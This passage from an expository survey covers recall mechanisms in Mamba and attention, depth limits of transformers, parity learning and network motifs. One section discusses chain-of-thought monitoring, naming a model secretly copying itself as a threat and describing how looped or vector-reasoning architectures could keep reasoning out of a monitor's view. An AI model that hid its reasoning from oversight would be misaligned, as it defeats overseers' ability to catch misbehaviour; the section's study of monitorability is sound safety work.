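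They then used activation patching to follow the information. They first replaced the relevant letter, the earlier C in the example, with another token, so that the network could no longer find the answer. Next they restored the original vector at one position, between the first layer and the second. If the answer comes back, the information needed for it had reached that position by then. The numbers below are the probabilities of the correct answer, for each architecture at its best size:

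| | Original | Letter replaced | Restored at the letter | Restored at the digit | Restored at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.9% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 98.9% | 8.2% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention without softmax that can run on a fixed-size memory. In both Based and ordinary attention, the first layer moves the letter's identity to its digit, which is the first step of induction. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that in Mamba, the first layer already moves the answer to the position of the question.

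Mamba seemed to do recall without induction, but its single layer could still contain both steps. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions. The models could do the task with a width of two or more, but failed almost completely with a width of one or no convolution. A convolution of width one covers only the current token, so the models failed exactly when the convolution could no longer connect neighbouring tokens.

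Next they patched the output of the convolution inside the first layer. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, restoring this output at the next letter brought the answer back. In the example, the convolution at F takes in both C and 3, and the recurrent memory then stores them together. So Mamba does use induction, but the recurrent memory only retrieves a link that the convolution has already made. The Hyena architecture also has a convolution but reached a probability of only 29.9 per cent, so having one doesn't guarantee success.

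Koren and colleagues give the same two steps as equations for their simplified layer. Let $x_t$ be the vector of the token at position $t$. The convolution places $x_{t-1}$ beside $x_t$, and the memory adds up the products of the two over the whole sequence. When the question $q$ arrives, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{\tau} x_\tau\,(x_{\tau-1} \cdot q)$$

If the vectors of different tokens are at right angles and have length one, the dot product is 1 where the previous token is C and 0 everywhere else, so only the 3 is left. This needs as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. With fewer dimensions, the vectors are only roughly at right angles, and every other pair adds a little noise. The memory requirement above follows from keeping that noise small. When Koren and colleagues translated a trained model's state back into vocabulary terms, they could read off approximately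 which letter went with which digit.

In their circuit, the link forms at the digit, whereas in most of Arora and colleagues' models it formed at the next letter. A convolution four tokens wide allows either position, but with a width of two, only the digit's window contains both the letter and the digit. The architecture requires some link between neighbours, and training determines where it forms.

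Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, in which paired items need not be adjacent. They compare it to reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then "The chicken was eaten by", where a model has to connect "chicken" to "John" however many words separate them. They generated sequences with this kind of structure from an artificial grammar.

Mamba did best of all the architectures on this task. Without its convolution, it still learned the task and gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4 per cent, slightly higher than Based did. Patching showed that the mechanism had changed and that Mamba had now learned induction in two layers, as attention does. Restoring the vector at the answer token now brought back most of the lost performance.

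So Mamba doesn't always need its convolution to link the items of a pair, since its recurrent memory can learn to link them. Perhaps a Mamba model without a convolution could also do the first task, and failed only because training didn't find the solution. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, since the grammar had a vocabulary of only 20 tokens and some pairs were more likely than others, but the possibility is worth testing.

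### Missing the right learning rate

In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that two-layer attention learned recall over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba's accuracy was close to zero at most rates and nearly perfect in a narrow window. An influential 2023 study of recall by Simran Arora and colleagues had used a coarser set of learning rates. With a finer set, Mamba could handle sequences much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested it could not.

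They then removed components from one-layer models with tuned learning rates:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without the convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without gating | 98% |

Removing the convolution made almost no difference to Mamba, which conflicts with the finding that Mamba fails without it. Arora and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates, but the values they tested may have missed the window that works. The results may also differ because Arora and colleagues asked one question per sequence, while Okpekpe and Orvieto asked several, which gives a network more to learn from in each sequence.

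Okpekpe and Orvieto measured these models' accuracy and loss but did not patch them, so their result shows that one layer of Mamba can do recall without a convolution, but not how it links a letter to its digit. A Mamba model that has a convolution may still use it in the way Arora and colleagues found.

A sudden drop in the loss during training is not, on its own, good evidence that a network has induction heads. In ordinary transformers with more than one layer, the loss drops suddenly as induction heads form. But Okpekpe and Orvieto saw a similar drop in one-layer attention models whose accuracy started low and never improved. They suggest that these models were starting to form an induction circuit that they could not complete.

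The shape of a model also mattered. On a copying task, a Mamba model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 failed completely. Doubling the layers raised accuracy to only 16 per cent, but widening the 12-layer model to 1,408 raised it to 100 per cent. Both larger models had about 150 million parameters. If they stored the same amount per unit of width in each layer, the deeper one had more memory in total ($24 \times 1{,}024$ against $12 \times 1{,}408$), so a prediction based on total memory alone would have been wrong.

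Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that a recurrent model can be so sensitive to the learning rate because its memory decays. As a pair fades from the state, the training signal that would teach the model to store it also shrinks. In their tests, DeltaNet, which updates its memory without such a decay, learned almost as reliably as a transformer. This is consistent with their explanation, but DeltaNet also differs from Mamba in other ways.

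### Changing one component at a time

A Mamba layer combines a convolution, a gate and a particular way of updating its memory, so comparing it with a different architecture changes all three at once. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) changed them one at a time and kept the memory at 1,024 numbers. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and the models in this comparison have only about 29,000 parameters.

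They compared two kinds of memory. One uses the delta rule:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Before storing a new value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$, the model removes some of what the memory $S$ already holds under that key. $\beta_t$ controls how much it replaces, and $\alpha_t$ makes the whole memory fade. The other kind of memory is diagonal, as in Mamba-2. It fades and takes in new information but can't erase only what is stored under one key.

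With 32 pairs to remember, average accuracy was as follows:

| Memory | Learning rate | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | Same for both | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Delta rule | Tuned for each | 0.870 | 0.999 |
| Diagonal | Same for both | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| Diagonal | Tuned without convolution only | 0.172 | 0.592 |

At the same learning rate, adding the convolution raised accuracy by about 0.45 with either memory, although the convolution stores nothing beyond its window of four tokens. Tuning the learning rate of the delta-rule model without the convolution cut the gap to about 0.13, so most of the original gap came from a poor learning rate. In the diagonal model, tuning hardly helped, and a gap of 0.42 remained. That gap would be larger if tuning also improved the version with the convolution.

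These results therefore partly support both sides of the earlier disagreement. As Okpekpe and Orvieto argued, the choice of learning rate can make a merely helpful component look essential. But for one kind of memory, no learning rate that Boesch and Wee tried made up for the lack of a convolution. They tried only three rates, spanning a factor of ten, and their version of Mamba-2 learns less well than the official one, which reached 0.955 when tuned. A larger or finer search could still find a rate that works.

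The type of memory mattered much less once a convolution was present. In a third design, where erasing can be turned on or off without changing anything else, erasing raised accuracy from 0.390 to 0.653 without a convolution, but only from 0.958 to 0.992 with one. A researcher who compared a delta-rule model without a convolution to a standard Mamba model could conclude that Mamba has the better memory, when the difference comes from the convolution. With 16 times as much memory, every version solved every setting.

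Results from a small number of runs can also be misleading. After three runs, a fading memory seemed to lower accuracy by 0.32, but after 20 runs the difference had disappeared. Boesch and Wee report this correction, but their preprint's closing discussion still gives the drop as 0.32, which is one more reason to treat the paper as preliminary.

### Teaching a network to wait

Boesch and Wee also found a failure that looked much more like an architectural limit. They put only four pairs at the start of a sequence, followed by irrelevant tokens and then the question. Attention answered perfectly, but every fixed-memory model they tried performed at chance, about 0.019, even on sequences of 64 tokens.

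Boesch and Wee suggest that the network never learned to protect the four pairs from the irrelevant tokens. Training gave it little information about what to keep, because each sequence had only one answer to learn from. Limited capacity can't explain the low accuracy, because the delta-rule model with a convolution could recall 32 pairs almost perfectly. Gradual forgetting doesn't fit either, since accuracy was no better at 64 tokens than at 256.

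They then trained the network with a curriculum, a planned change of difficulty, in which the question sometimes came immediately after the pairs and sometimes after a long gap. Accuracy at the longest distance rose from 0.021 to 1.000 with no change to the architecture.

That was the best case. With the curriculum, seven of ten runs reached an accuracy above 0.8. Boesch and Wee contrast this with one run in ten for networks trained without it, but those networks also had four questions per sequence instead of one. In a fairer comparison, with four questions for both groups, six runs with the curriculum passed 0.8, against one without it (p = 0.06). The curriculum probably helps, but ten runs are too few to measure how much.

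Longer sequences required a different schedule. At 256 tokens, choosing the gap at random failed in all nine attempts, while gradually widening it succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, widening the gap on a fixed timetable failed in all six runs, but widening it only while the network kept answering well succeeded in all six. A researcher who had stopped after a failed schedule might have reported a maximum length for the architecture.

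Curricula can also cause problems for attention. A transformer with learned absolute positions had no difficulty when the pairs stayed in one place, but failed in all five runs when their distance from the question varied. With rotary positional encoding, six of ten runs succeeded. Here again, architectures that share the label "attention" performed differently because of a single component, the positional encoding.

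### Naming the component

"Attention" and "fixed-size memory" are labels for whole designs, but recall takes two operations, and designs can use different components for each. The model has to link each digit to the letter before it, then retrieve that link when the question arrives. A two-layer transformer uses attention for both. Based links with a convolution and retrieves with linear attention, while Mamba usually links with its convolution and retrieves with its recurrent memory. This is why one layer of Mamba can succeed where one ordinary attention layer fails, although a reader would expect the opposite from the labels.

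Explaining recall in terms of these operations also gives better predictions. A single wide attention layer fails at recall until it gets a convolution or smeared keys. One would expect this if recall requires a link between neighbouring tokens, but not if having attention were enough.

Claims about what an architecture can represent need different evidence from claims about what it learns. A single successful run shows that a network can represent a solution and that training can find it, but a failed run doesn't show that no solution exists or that another learning rate or curriculum would also fail. Researchers need a proof, such as the one about copying, to show that an architecture cannot represent a solution, and many runs, with each architecture tuned separately, to show that a solution is hard to learn.

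By this standard, the 98 per cent accuracy of a Mamba model without a convolution shows that Mamba can do recall without one, but not how it does so or whether it usually learns to. Patching that model at the letter, the digit and the question would show where it links the letter to the digit.

Changing the learning rate or curriculum can't increase the number of pairs a fixed-size state can hold. The toy tasks rarely come close to that limit, but a model that has to answer questions about any of several thousand facts in a long document may well reach it. In that case, the model fails because its memory is too small.

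## Fixed depth and problems that need many steps

A transformer language model can also fail because it passes every token through a fixed number of layers, which may be too few for a problem that takes many steps in a set order. This would be an explanation by constraint, like the proof about "exclusive or", but a weaker one, because it depends on an unproved assumption and doesn't show how long a problem must be before a particular network fails.

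### Five balls and a list of swaps

Suppose five balls lie in a row, and a text lists three swaps: positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball that started in position 5 ends up in position 3. Anyone can work this out by updating the arrangement after each swap. Unlike recall, this task needs little memory, since there are only 120 possible arrangements and 7 bits are enough to store the current one. It is difficult because each swap applies to the arrangement that the earlier swaps produced.

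A recurrent neural network (RNN) updates its state with a nonlinear function after every token, so a single layer can track an arrangement through a list of swaps of any length. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, using only the outputs of the layer below, so it can't use its own result for swap 99 when it processes swap 100.

Keeping track of a changing situation like this is called state tracking. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the problem of the five balls is part of many other tasks, such as running Python code that swaps variables or following a story in which people trade coins. Tracking a chess board also includes the problem if each move is written only as a starting square and a destination. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the board easier to track.

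### Transformers as threshold circuits

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes the limit precise by translating transformers into threshold circuits. These are networks of logic gates, not the circuits that interpretability researchers look for in trained models. Each threshold gate takes any number of bits. One kind outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1, and the other outputs 1 if at most $k$ are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

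Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, there is a threshold circuit for each input length $n$ that gives the same answers. As $n$ grows, the number of gates grows no faster than some power of $n$, and the depth stays the same. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Each transformer layer becomes a fixed number of layers of gates because a threshold circuit can add up any number of terms in constant depth.

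The proof assumes that every number inside the transformer has a precision proportional to $\log n$, where $n is the length of the text in tokens. For a text of 65,536 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is 16. That many bits are enough to identify any position in the text, but not to pack the whole text into one number. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything a computer can assumed infinite precision. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is a stricter limit for very long texts.

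Composing permutations means working out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements. In 1989, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to $\log n$. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could compose these permutations, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can compose permutations of five objects, such as the five balls, for lists of every length.

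### Recurrence without state tracking

Since Mamba also carries a state forward, one might expect it to follow the swaps as an RNN does. Merrill and colleagues prove that it has the same limit as a transformer. They write the state after $t$ tokens as a sum over everything the model has read:

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\right)B_jx_j$$

The matrix $A_k$ determines what happens to the old state when token $k$ arrives. In Mamba it is diagonal, so it scales each number in the state separately, without moving any of them to another position. A product of diagonal matrices is several products of ordinary numbers, which a threshold circuit can compute in constant depth. A shallow circuit can therefore do in parallel the work that the model appears to do sequentially. In S4, an earlier state-space model, $A_k$ is the same for every token, and the same conclusion follows.

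A small change to the architecture removes the limit by letting $A_k$ be any matrix that depends on the current token, so it can swap two entries of the state. Merrill and colleagues call a model with this change IDS4 and prove that one layer can compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations.

They then trained all these models to read a sequence of permutations and report the combined permutation after each one. They used the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which make the task just as hard in theory as using all 120. One-layer RNNs and one-layer IDS4 models learned the task at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

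The theory predicts this result, but Transformers, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for longer sequences on a task where the theory doesn't predict it. This task also had 60 elements, and the order in which they are combined matters, but fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute the result. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures may be unable to compute everything that threshold circuits can, or that a fixed-depth solution may exist but training rarely finds it. If the second explanation is right, difficulty in training could also account for some of the extra layers on the permutation task. Needing more layers is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that a network has reached the limit in the theorem.

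### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, each new step requires only the last arrangement and the next swap. Each written token goes back in as input at the first layer, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

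Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a general version:

$$\text{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \text{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about $T(n)$ ordinary logic gates can solve. The right side is the set that fixed-depth transformers can solve when they write about $T(n)$ steps, use vectors whose length grows with $\log n$, and store each number in a constant number of bits.

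In their construction, each token the model writes is the output of one gate. Suppose the circuit computes "not $x_1$, and $x_2$", with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. The positional encoding at each step specifies the next gate and where its inputs are. Attention fetches $x_1$, the MLP applies "not", and the model writes 1. At the next step, attention fetches this 1 and $x_2$, the MLP applies "and", and the model writes the answer, 1. A circuit with a million gates takes a million tokens but no extra layers. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't prove that training would find them, and the weights can differ for each input length.

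A few written steps are not enough. If the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes 10 bits, it could write only 1,024 different texts. A fixed-depth circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one consistent with the model's own rules. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that a chain whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to it adds more. The content of the steps matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model did no better when it wrote a row of dots first than when it answered directly.

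Written steps could also help by giving a network more to learn from in training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained small transformers with only the final answer as a target, with a chain of thought, or with a "hint", which gave the correct intermediate results as extra targets at earlier positions but didn't let the network read them back as input. On permutations of five objects, only the networks with a chain of thought did well. The others mostly scored about 20 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing one number out of five. On addition modulo 7, which doesn't need many steps in sequence, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths. The extra information was therefore enough for a parallel problem but not for a sequential one, as the explanation from depth predicts.

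### How long is too long?

Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their result is asymptotic. It applies to sufficiently long inputs but doesn't specify how long, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers could still solve the problem for every input it ever receives.

One can also compose permutations in parallel. With a list of 1,000 swaps, the first round combines the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This leaves 500 permutations, and combining neighbours again leaves 250. After ten rounds, one permutation is left, which is the effect of the whole list. Doubling the list adds only one round.

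*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can use this kind of shortcut. Depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough for a large class of state-tracking problems, including the swaps, and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. If each round took four layers, a network with 96 layers, like GPT-3, could fit 24 rounds and in principle combine over 16 million swaps. So if a large model that writes nothing down loses track of the balls after 30 swaps, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, which must involve what the model learned.

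### Representing parity and learning it

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows that these two questions can have very different answers. A person would probably count the ones or keep a running answer, but a shallow threshold circuit can compute parity because the order of the bits doesn't matter.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first evidence that transformers have trouble with parity. As *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) explains, Hahn proved that a fixed number of layers can't compute parity if each attention head attends to exactly one position. Real heads use softmax and can attend to many positions. For these, Hahn showed the weaker result that if changing a single bit can change the answer, the network's confidence falls toward 50% as the string gets longer.

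Despite this apparent architectural limit, a transformer can recognise parity with perfect accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed one by hand in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. They also made its answers as confident as they liked by using layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector and can therefore enlarge a small difference. However, Li and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth transformer can compute parity for all lengths with a constant number of bits per number. A construction that works at every length therefore needs numbers that become more precise as the strings get longer.

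Transformers fail to learn parity on long strings even though weights that compute it exist. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by the shape of the loss. A function is sensitive if changing one bit is likely to change its output, and parity is as sensitive as possible because changing any bit always changes its output. Training rarely settles in very steep minima, where a tiny change to the weights greatly increases the error, and Hahn and Rofin show that a transformer that fits a function this sensitive must be in one.

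A simple case shows where the steepness could come from. If a head attends equally to all positions, its output is the proportion of ones. With 10 bits, the network has to answer differently for 0.5 and 0.6. With 1,000 bits, it has to distinguish 0.500 from 0.501, and the answer has to alternate at every such step from 0 to 1. A change in the weights that shifts this proportion by 0.001 would make nearly every answer wrong. In the majority task, where the network decides whether most of the bits are ones, the same shift would matter only near one half. Hahn and Rofin found that in trained networks the loss became steeper with length for parity but not for majority.

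Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, argue that the starting point of training is also an obstacle. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with some low-sensitivity strings. Parity has no such strings, and they conclude that functions like it are unlearnable. Their conclusion presumably applies only to long strings, since Li and colleagues found in experiments that one layer was enough for parity.

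Writing out steps also helps with parity, even though the problem doesn't require the extra depth. For the string 1011, a model can write the running answers 1, 1, 0, 1. Each depends on only the previous answer and the next input bit, not the whole string. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), this makes the loss minimum far less steep. So if a model solves a problem only when it writes out its reasoning, it may have too few layers, or it may have failed to learn a solution that its layers could carry out. More or better training could fix only the second problem.

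### Does hard reasoning have to appear in text?

This difference matters for AI safety, because developers use chains of thought to monitor their models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag signs that it intends to misbehave. They give two reasons why this may work. A model may tend to reason in text even when it doesn't have to, or it may be unable to do the task otherwise. The second reason is an argument from architecture:

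1. Inside a transformer, information passes from lower layers to higher ones, never the other way. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only as a written token.
2. A chain of reasoning with more steps in sequence than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through the text.
3. Some of the most serious misbehaviour, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably requires long chains of planning.
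4. So some of the reasoning behind it will appear where a monitor can read it.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on the architecture, so a change of architecture could undermine them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns them into a measurement. A system's opaque serial depth is the length of its longest computation between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same thing. Each operation counted takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added in parallel and then their sums added together. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output has a depth of at most $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

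For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds only 8. Other designs grow much faster. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of the vectors and $T_{cot}$ is the number of reasoning steps:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
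| Transformer that reasons in text | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Network with recurrent layers | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors instead of text | $L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model that stores vectors and reuses them across queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

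The measure is useful for comparing architectures but can't determine which tasks require written reasoning. A depth of several thousand simple operations could in theory be enough for a very long list of swaps, as the pairing method shows, and perhaps for much planning. Trained models are much less efficient than the best possible circuit, so they probably need text far sooner. How much sooner depends on their weights. Korbak and colleagues recommend directly measuring how well models solve hard problems without writing anything down.

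*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which points are readable, which developers can apply before training. A written token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce such tokens from human-made material, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. It could grow faster in a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but a developer could easily add more passes.

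### Necessary text that nobody can read

Even if a model has to write out intermediate steps, a monitor may not be able to understand them. In an extreme example, the construction by Li and colleagues, every token is necessary and the text contains every step, but the text is a string of zeros and ones that means nothing to a reader without the circuit diagram. The theorem guarantees that writing makes the computation possible, but the writing need not resemble an explanation.

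Korbak and colleagues accept this. They expect current models to write readable reasoning because these models first learned from human text, and they warn that further training could weaken the habit. The architecture therefore explains why models write out their reasoning, but its readability comes from the training data. They add that a chain of thought can leave out relevant reasoning, since reasoning that fits within the model's layers need not be written down, and that some harmful actions may take little reasoning.

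Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out of their rule. They count a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training garbles it, because otherwise nobody could calculate the depth in advance. They therefore recommend using depth alongside direct measurements of the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer.

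In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, so greater depth is an obvious possible cause. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They consider the cause unclear. Astra's training presumably differs too, and only an ablation comparing the architecture with and without the loops could separate the effect of the loops from that of training.

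Several safety experts quoted by Fortune worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared other companies would adopt looped transformers and extend them until none of a model's reasoning had to appear in text.

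## Recurring wiring patterns in trained networks

Designers set the softmax attention, causal mask and number of layers before training, but researchers also look for wiring patterns that form during training. Some count small arrangements of connections to find those that occur more often than expected by chance. Others work out what groups of units compute, then notice that the same arrangement recurs. Counting has so far explained little about behaviour, partly because the layered design or the choice of random baseline can make an arrangement look unusually common. The second approach has explained more, mainly in image models.

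### Counting a pattern

The search for network motifs that Milo and colleagues introduced treats a network as nodes joined by arrows and has four steps:

1. List the small patterns of interest, such as every way of connecting three nodes.
2. Count how often each one occurs in the network.
3. Generate many random networks that share some properties with the real one, and count the same patterns there.
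4. Compute a Z-score, which expresses the difference in standard deviations:

$$Z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \langle N_{\text{random}}\rangle}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

In an invented example, a researcher prunes the 32 possible connections between eight inputs and four hidden units down to eight. One unit keeps six inputs, two units keep one each, and the last keeps none. The researcher then counts pairs of inputs that feed the same unit. The first unit has $6 \times 5/2 = 15$ such pairs and the others have none. If the eight connections were placed at random among the 32 positions, they would form 6.32 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.76. The Z-score is therefore $(15 - 6.32)/1.76 \approx 4.9$, high enough that most researchers would accept the pattern as a motif.

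### A filter made of three genes

The best-known network motif, the feedforward loop, comes from gene regulation. Gene X regulates gene Y, and X and Y jointly regulate gene Z. Each arrow in the network means that the protein from one gene turns another gene up or down. Mangan and Alon (2003), in *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, distinguish eight types of loop, because each of the three arrows can represent either activation or repression.

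Suppose all three arrows represent activation, Z needs both X and Y, and Y takes ten minutes to build up. If a signal switches X on for five minutes, Y never reaches an effective level and Z stays off. If the signal lasts an hour, Z comes on after ten minutes and switches off as soon as X does. The loop therefore responds only to lasting signals. Because it delays switching on but not switching off, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon call this a sign-sensitive delay in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*. The bacterium *E. coli* has such a loop in the system that lets it use the sugar arabinose, according to *Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feed-forward loops*.

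This is a good mechanistic explanation, but it depends on more than the wiring. *Systems Modeling at Multiple Levels of Regulation* points out that if either X or Y is enough to activate Z, the same wiring delays switching off instead. Z then comes on at once and stays on until Y has faded. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* traces the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between its two routes and the rule by which Z combines them, neither of which a wiring diagram shows. The explanation also doesn't establish that cells benefit from the filtering, and *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) still describes the biological importance of the delay as a hypothesis.

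### The same arrows, different functions

*On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* (2008) notes that biologists have often taken a motif's frequency as evidence that evolution selected it for a specific function. This inference fails if the motif has no single function.

In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) tested whether structure determines function in the bi-fan, a motif in which two genes both regulate the same two others. They simulated four variants from yeast, plus one of their own, with about 30 differential equations. Under steady inputs, one variant passed its two inputs through. Another gave a strong output only when both inputs were on, and a third did so when either was on. The last two had the same arrows and signs, and differed only in whether both proteins had to bind before the gene became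 active.

In artificial networks, too, the same wiring can compute different functions depending on the weights. The small network that computes "exclusive or" also contains a bi-fan, and with other weights it computes "or" or "and".

Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined every possible circuit in a simple model. Each of three genes is on or off, and a table gives its next state for each of the eight combinations of the three. Three tables with eight entries each can be filled in $2^{24}$ ways, giving nearly 17 million circuits with 104 distinct wirings. They defined a function as a pairing of one or more starting states with different stable end states, and 32,399 functions are possible. Every wiring could perform at least 12 of them, with a median of 994, so inferring a circuit's function from its wiring was unreliable. Inferring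 the wiring from the function was also unreliable, since 77 per cent of the functions could be performed by more than one wiring.

These numbers can also support the case for motifs. The feedforward loop can perform only 64 of the 32,399 functions, and a loop in which each gene regulates the next can perform only 12, so knowing the wiring rules out nearly all of the functions. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* (2021) states that structure "constrains, but does not determine, function".

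Three genes with no connections can perform the same 64 functions as the feedforward loop, so this measure doesn't distinguish the loop from having no wiring. Both arrangements end in one stable state wherever they start, so each can pair only one starting state with one end state, and there are $8 \times 8$ such pairs. The measure leaves out how long the circuit takes to settle, which the proposed filter depends on, and Payne and Wagner acknowledge that their model can't test for delays.

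Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, defend motifs by asking a more general question. Using the same model, they asked whether a circuit settles at all, rather than which end state it reaches. A feedforward loop always settles into one state. The circular loop may settle, or it may repeat a cycle of two, three or six states. In four real networks, including the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, patterns that allow many cycle lengths tended to be rare. So wiring can determine the general kind of dynamics without determining the particular function. This partly answers the objection, but a researcher who wants to know what a circuit computes usually wants the particular function.

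### Motifs in artificial networks

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for motifs in a small classifier with 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and four outputs. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so they treated weights close to zero as absent and grouped the rest by sign and strength. They trained the network on two artificial datasets, one with a hierarchy of categories and one with four independent clusters, and tried three ways of choosing the random initial weights.

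Zambra and colleagues found that two patterns of four units stood out whichever initial weights they used. One was the diamond, in which one unit feeds two others and both of these feed a fourth. They call the other bi-parallel. Both patterns are also typical of the signalling networks in cells, and they suggest that neural networks and cells may process information with similar building blocks.

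This is doubtful because the diamond and bi-parallel patterns were already the most prominent before training. Zambra and colleagues accept that the layered design itself might produce them. They also found that networks learned faster when these patterns were stronger at the start, and suggest that the patterns helped. However, the two methods that gave stronger patterns also gave larger initial weights, which could affect both the speed of learning and the number of connections that pass the threshold.

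Patterns of six units varied more with the dataset and the initial weights, but Zambra and colleagues could not tell how much of this variation was noise from training. As a better test, they propose starting a network with the patterns that are normally rare and seeing whether training removes them.

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, studied much larger networks that control a simulated hawkmoth. They trained 350 networks to predict the forces that would take the moth from its state at the start of a short flight to a given position at the end. The networks had the same architecture but different random initial weights. Each had hidden layers of 400, 400, 400 and 16 units, and about 330,000 connections. Zahn and colleagues then repeatedly removed the weakest connections and retrained the networks, until 98 per cent of the connections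 were gone.

The frequencies of eight wiring patterns in each pruned network were compared with those in 1,000 random networks that had the same number of units and connections in every layer. All eight patterns had average Z-scores above 10 or below −10. Chains of three or four units were much rarer than in the random networks. Bi-fans, diamonds and units with several inputs or several outputs were much more common. The profile was similar across the 350 pruned networks and grew more extreme as pruning went on.

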